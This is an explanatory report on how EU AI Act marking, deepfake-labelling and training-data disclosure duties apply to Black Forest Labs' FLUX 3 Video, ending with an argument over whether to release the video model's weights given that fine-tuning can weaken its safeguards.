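| 10 June | European Commission publishes a code of practice on marking and labelling |
| 16 July | Date BFL gives for placing FLUX 3 on the EU market |
| 23 July | Early access to the video generator begins |
| 27 July | Digital Omnibus takes effect |
| 2 August | Marking duty begins for new systems |
| 4 August | FLUX 3 Video becomes generally available |
| 2 December | Marking duty begins for older systems |

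It is unclear which deadline applied to FLUX 3 Video, because early access began before 2 August and the general release came after it. BFL's date of 16 July refers to the underlying model, whereas the marking duty applies to the system that customers use. The uncertainty affects only clips made between August and December, since the duty now applies either way. FLUX Video Edit and FLUX 3 Max both came out after 2 August, so if they count as new systems, the later deadline never applied to them.

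People who publish deepfakes have a separate duty to label them clearly for viewers, which BFL's invisible record doesn't fulfil. If an agency uses FLUX 3 Video to show a real minister giving a speech that never took place, BFL has to make the file detectable as synthetic, and the agency has to tell the audience that the video is a deepfake.

The code of practice covering both duties is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). It will probably still be a reference point for judging whether a company complies, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026). The Commission added guidelines on 20 July. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that companies don't have to mark material already in circulation before 2 August.

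Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The Omnibus also bans AI systems designed to generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child abuse material. The transition period for this ban ended on 2 December. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* describes it as a ban on "nudifier" apps. FLUX 3 Video isn't designed to generate such material, but an app built on it could be. BFL's usage policy forbids customers from building one.

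*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German statutes and hypothetical cases, found that providers as well as users may be criminally liable when users generate child abuse material, depending on the circumstances. Black Forest Labs has staff in Freiburg, so it has a strong reason to keep its filters working.

### What BFL disclosed about its training data

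The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. BFL published its summary for FLUX 3 as *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). The form lists an American company, Black Forest Labs Inc. of San Francisco, as the provider and the German company in Freiburg as its EU representative. The Act still applies because BFL offers the model on the EU market.

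Providers must complete the form before placing a model on the market. BFL's form, version 1.0, is dated 1 August, 16 days after BFL's own date for placing FLUX 3 on the market, so BFL appears to have completed it late.

The summary answers some of the questions that BFL left open in July:

| Question | BFL's answer |
|---|---|
| Amount of video | More than 1 million hours |
| Amount of separate audio | 10,000 to 1 million hours |
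| Number of images | More than 1 billion |
| Sources | Public, licensed and other private collections, customers' prompts and images, and AI-generated images and video |
| Web crawling by BFL or on its behalf | None |
| Most recent data | June 2026 |

BFL gives only one example of the public datasets, Egocentric-100K. It obtained other material through confidential agreements and doesn't list the sellers. A seller may have collected its videos from the web, so BFL's answer of "None" for web crawling doesn't rule out that the material includes such videos.

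For copyright holders, the main gap concerns opt-outs. EU law lets them reserve their works from data mining. Asked on the form how it respects these reservations, BFL answers that its suppliers "implement a variety of measures" to comply with the law. A film-maker who has opted out can't tell from this whether a supplier sold the film to BFL anyway.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin graded Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 summary on 4 August. It gave a B for transparency (76%) and a C for usefulness (59%), and asked for more detail, in particular about the private collections. Those grades seem fair. Providers can choose broad ranges on the form, and BFL had already given a more precise figure for video in July: tens of millions of hours.

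California also has a disclosure law. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure*, dated 9 June, describes the FLUX family's data as text and images. The document predates FLUX 3 and doesn't mention video or sound, so the European form is a much better source.

### Should BFL release the video weights?

BFL may still release the weights of its video generator. In July, VentureBeat quoted BFL describing the promised FLUX 3 Dev as open-weight access to a backbone for video, audio, images and actions.

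In its February post, BFL argues that open models support competition, innovation and security. Researchers would gain the most from an open video model. They could examine FLUX 3's internal features, repeat tests of physical understanding without paying for every clip, and look for faults that BFL has missed. Speakers of a language that FLUX 3 handles badly could improve the model themselves. Customers would also depend less on a few suppliers, who can raise prices, withdraw a model or tighten its filters at short notice.

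Open weights let researchers study what a model does, but without the training data they can't trace where it learned to do it. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* found no list of data sources for FLUX.2 [dev], BFL's earlier open-weight image model, which people can download only after meeting access conditions.

The case against an open release is that BFL would lose control of the safeguards outside the model. It couldn't refuse a request on someone else's computer, suspend the user or sign the clip. BFL provides filters with its open image models and requires people to use them, but someone who intends to break the law has little reason to comply. BFL acknowledges that it can't fully recall an open model.

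The safeguards trained into the model would remain at first. BFL expects them to make harmful modification harder, but states that Cinder's tests couldn't directly measure how well the safeguards withstand further training. This gap is crucial because people used further training to make the Flux variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted.

A better open video model could increase misuse even though MiniMax H3 already has open weights. Stable Diffusion had been open for two years when Flux arrived in August 2024, yet uploads of variants that imitate real people jumped that month. Supporters of release can argue that one more open model might change little because the harm is already possible. The jump doesn't disprove this, but it is a reason to doubt it.

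Before deciding whether to release the weights, BFL could have an outside firm train copies of the video model on harmless substitutes for the forbidden material, measure how quickly the safeguards weaken, and run the same test on H3 for comparison. If FLUX 3 held up much better, releasing it would add little to the risk H3 already poses. If it didn't, BFL could still give vetted researchers and studios access to the weights under contract, as it must have done with fal, and withhold them from everyone else.
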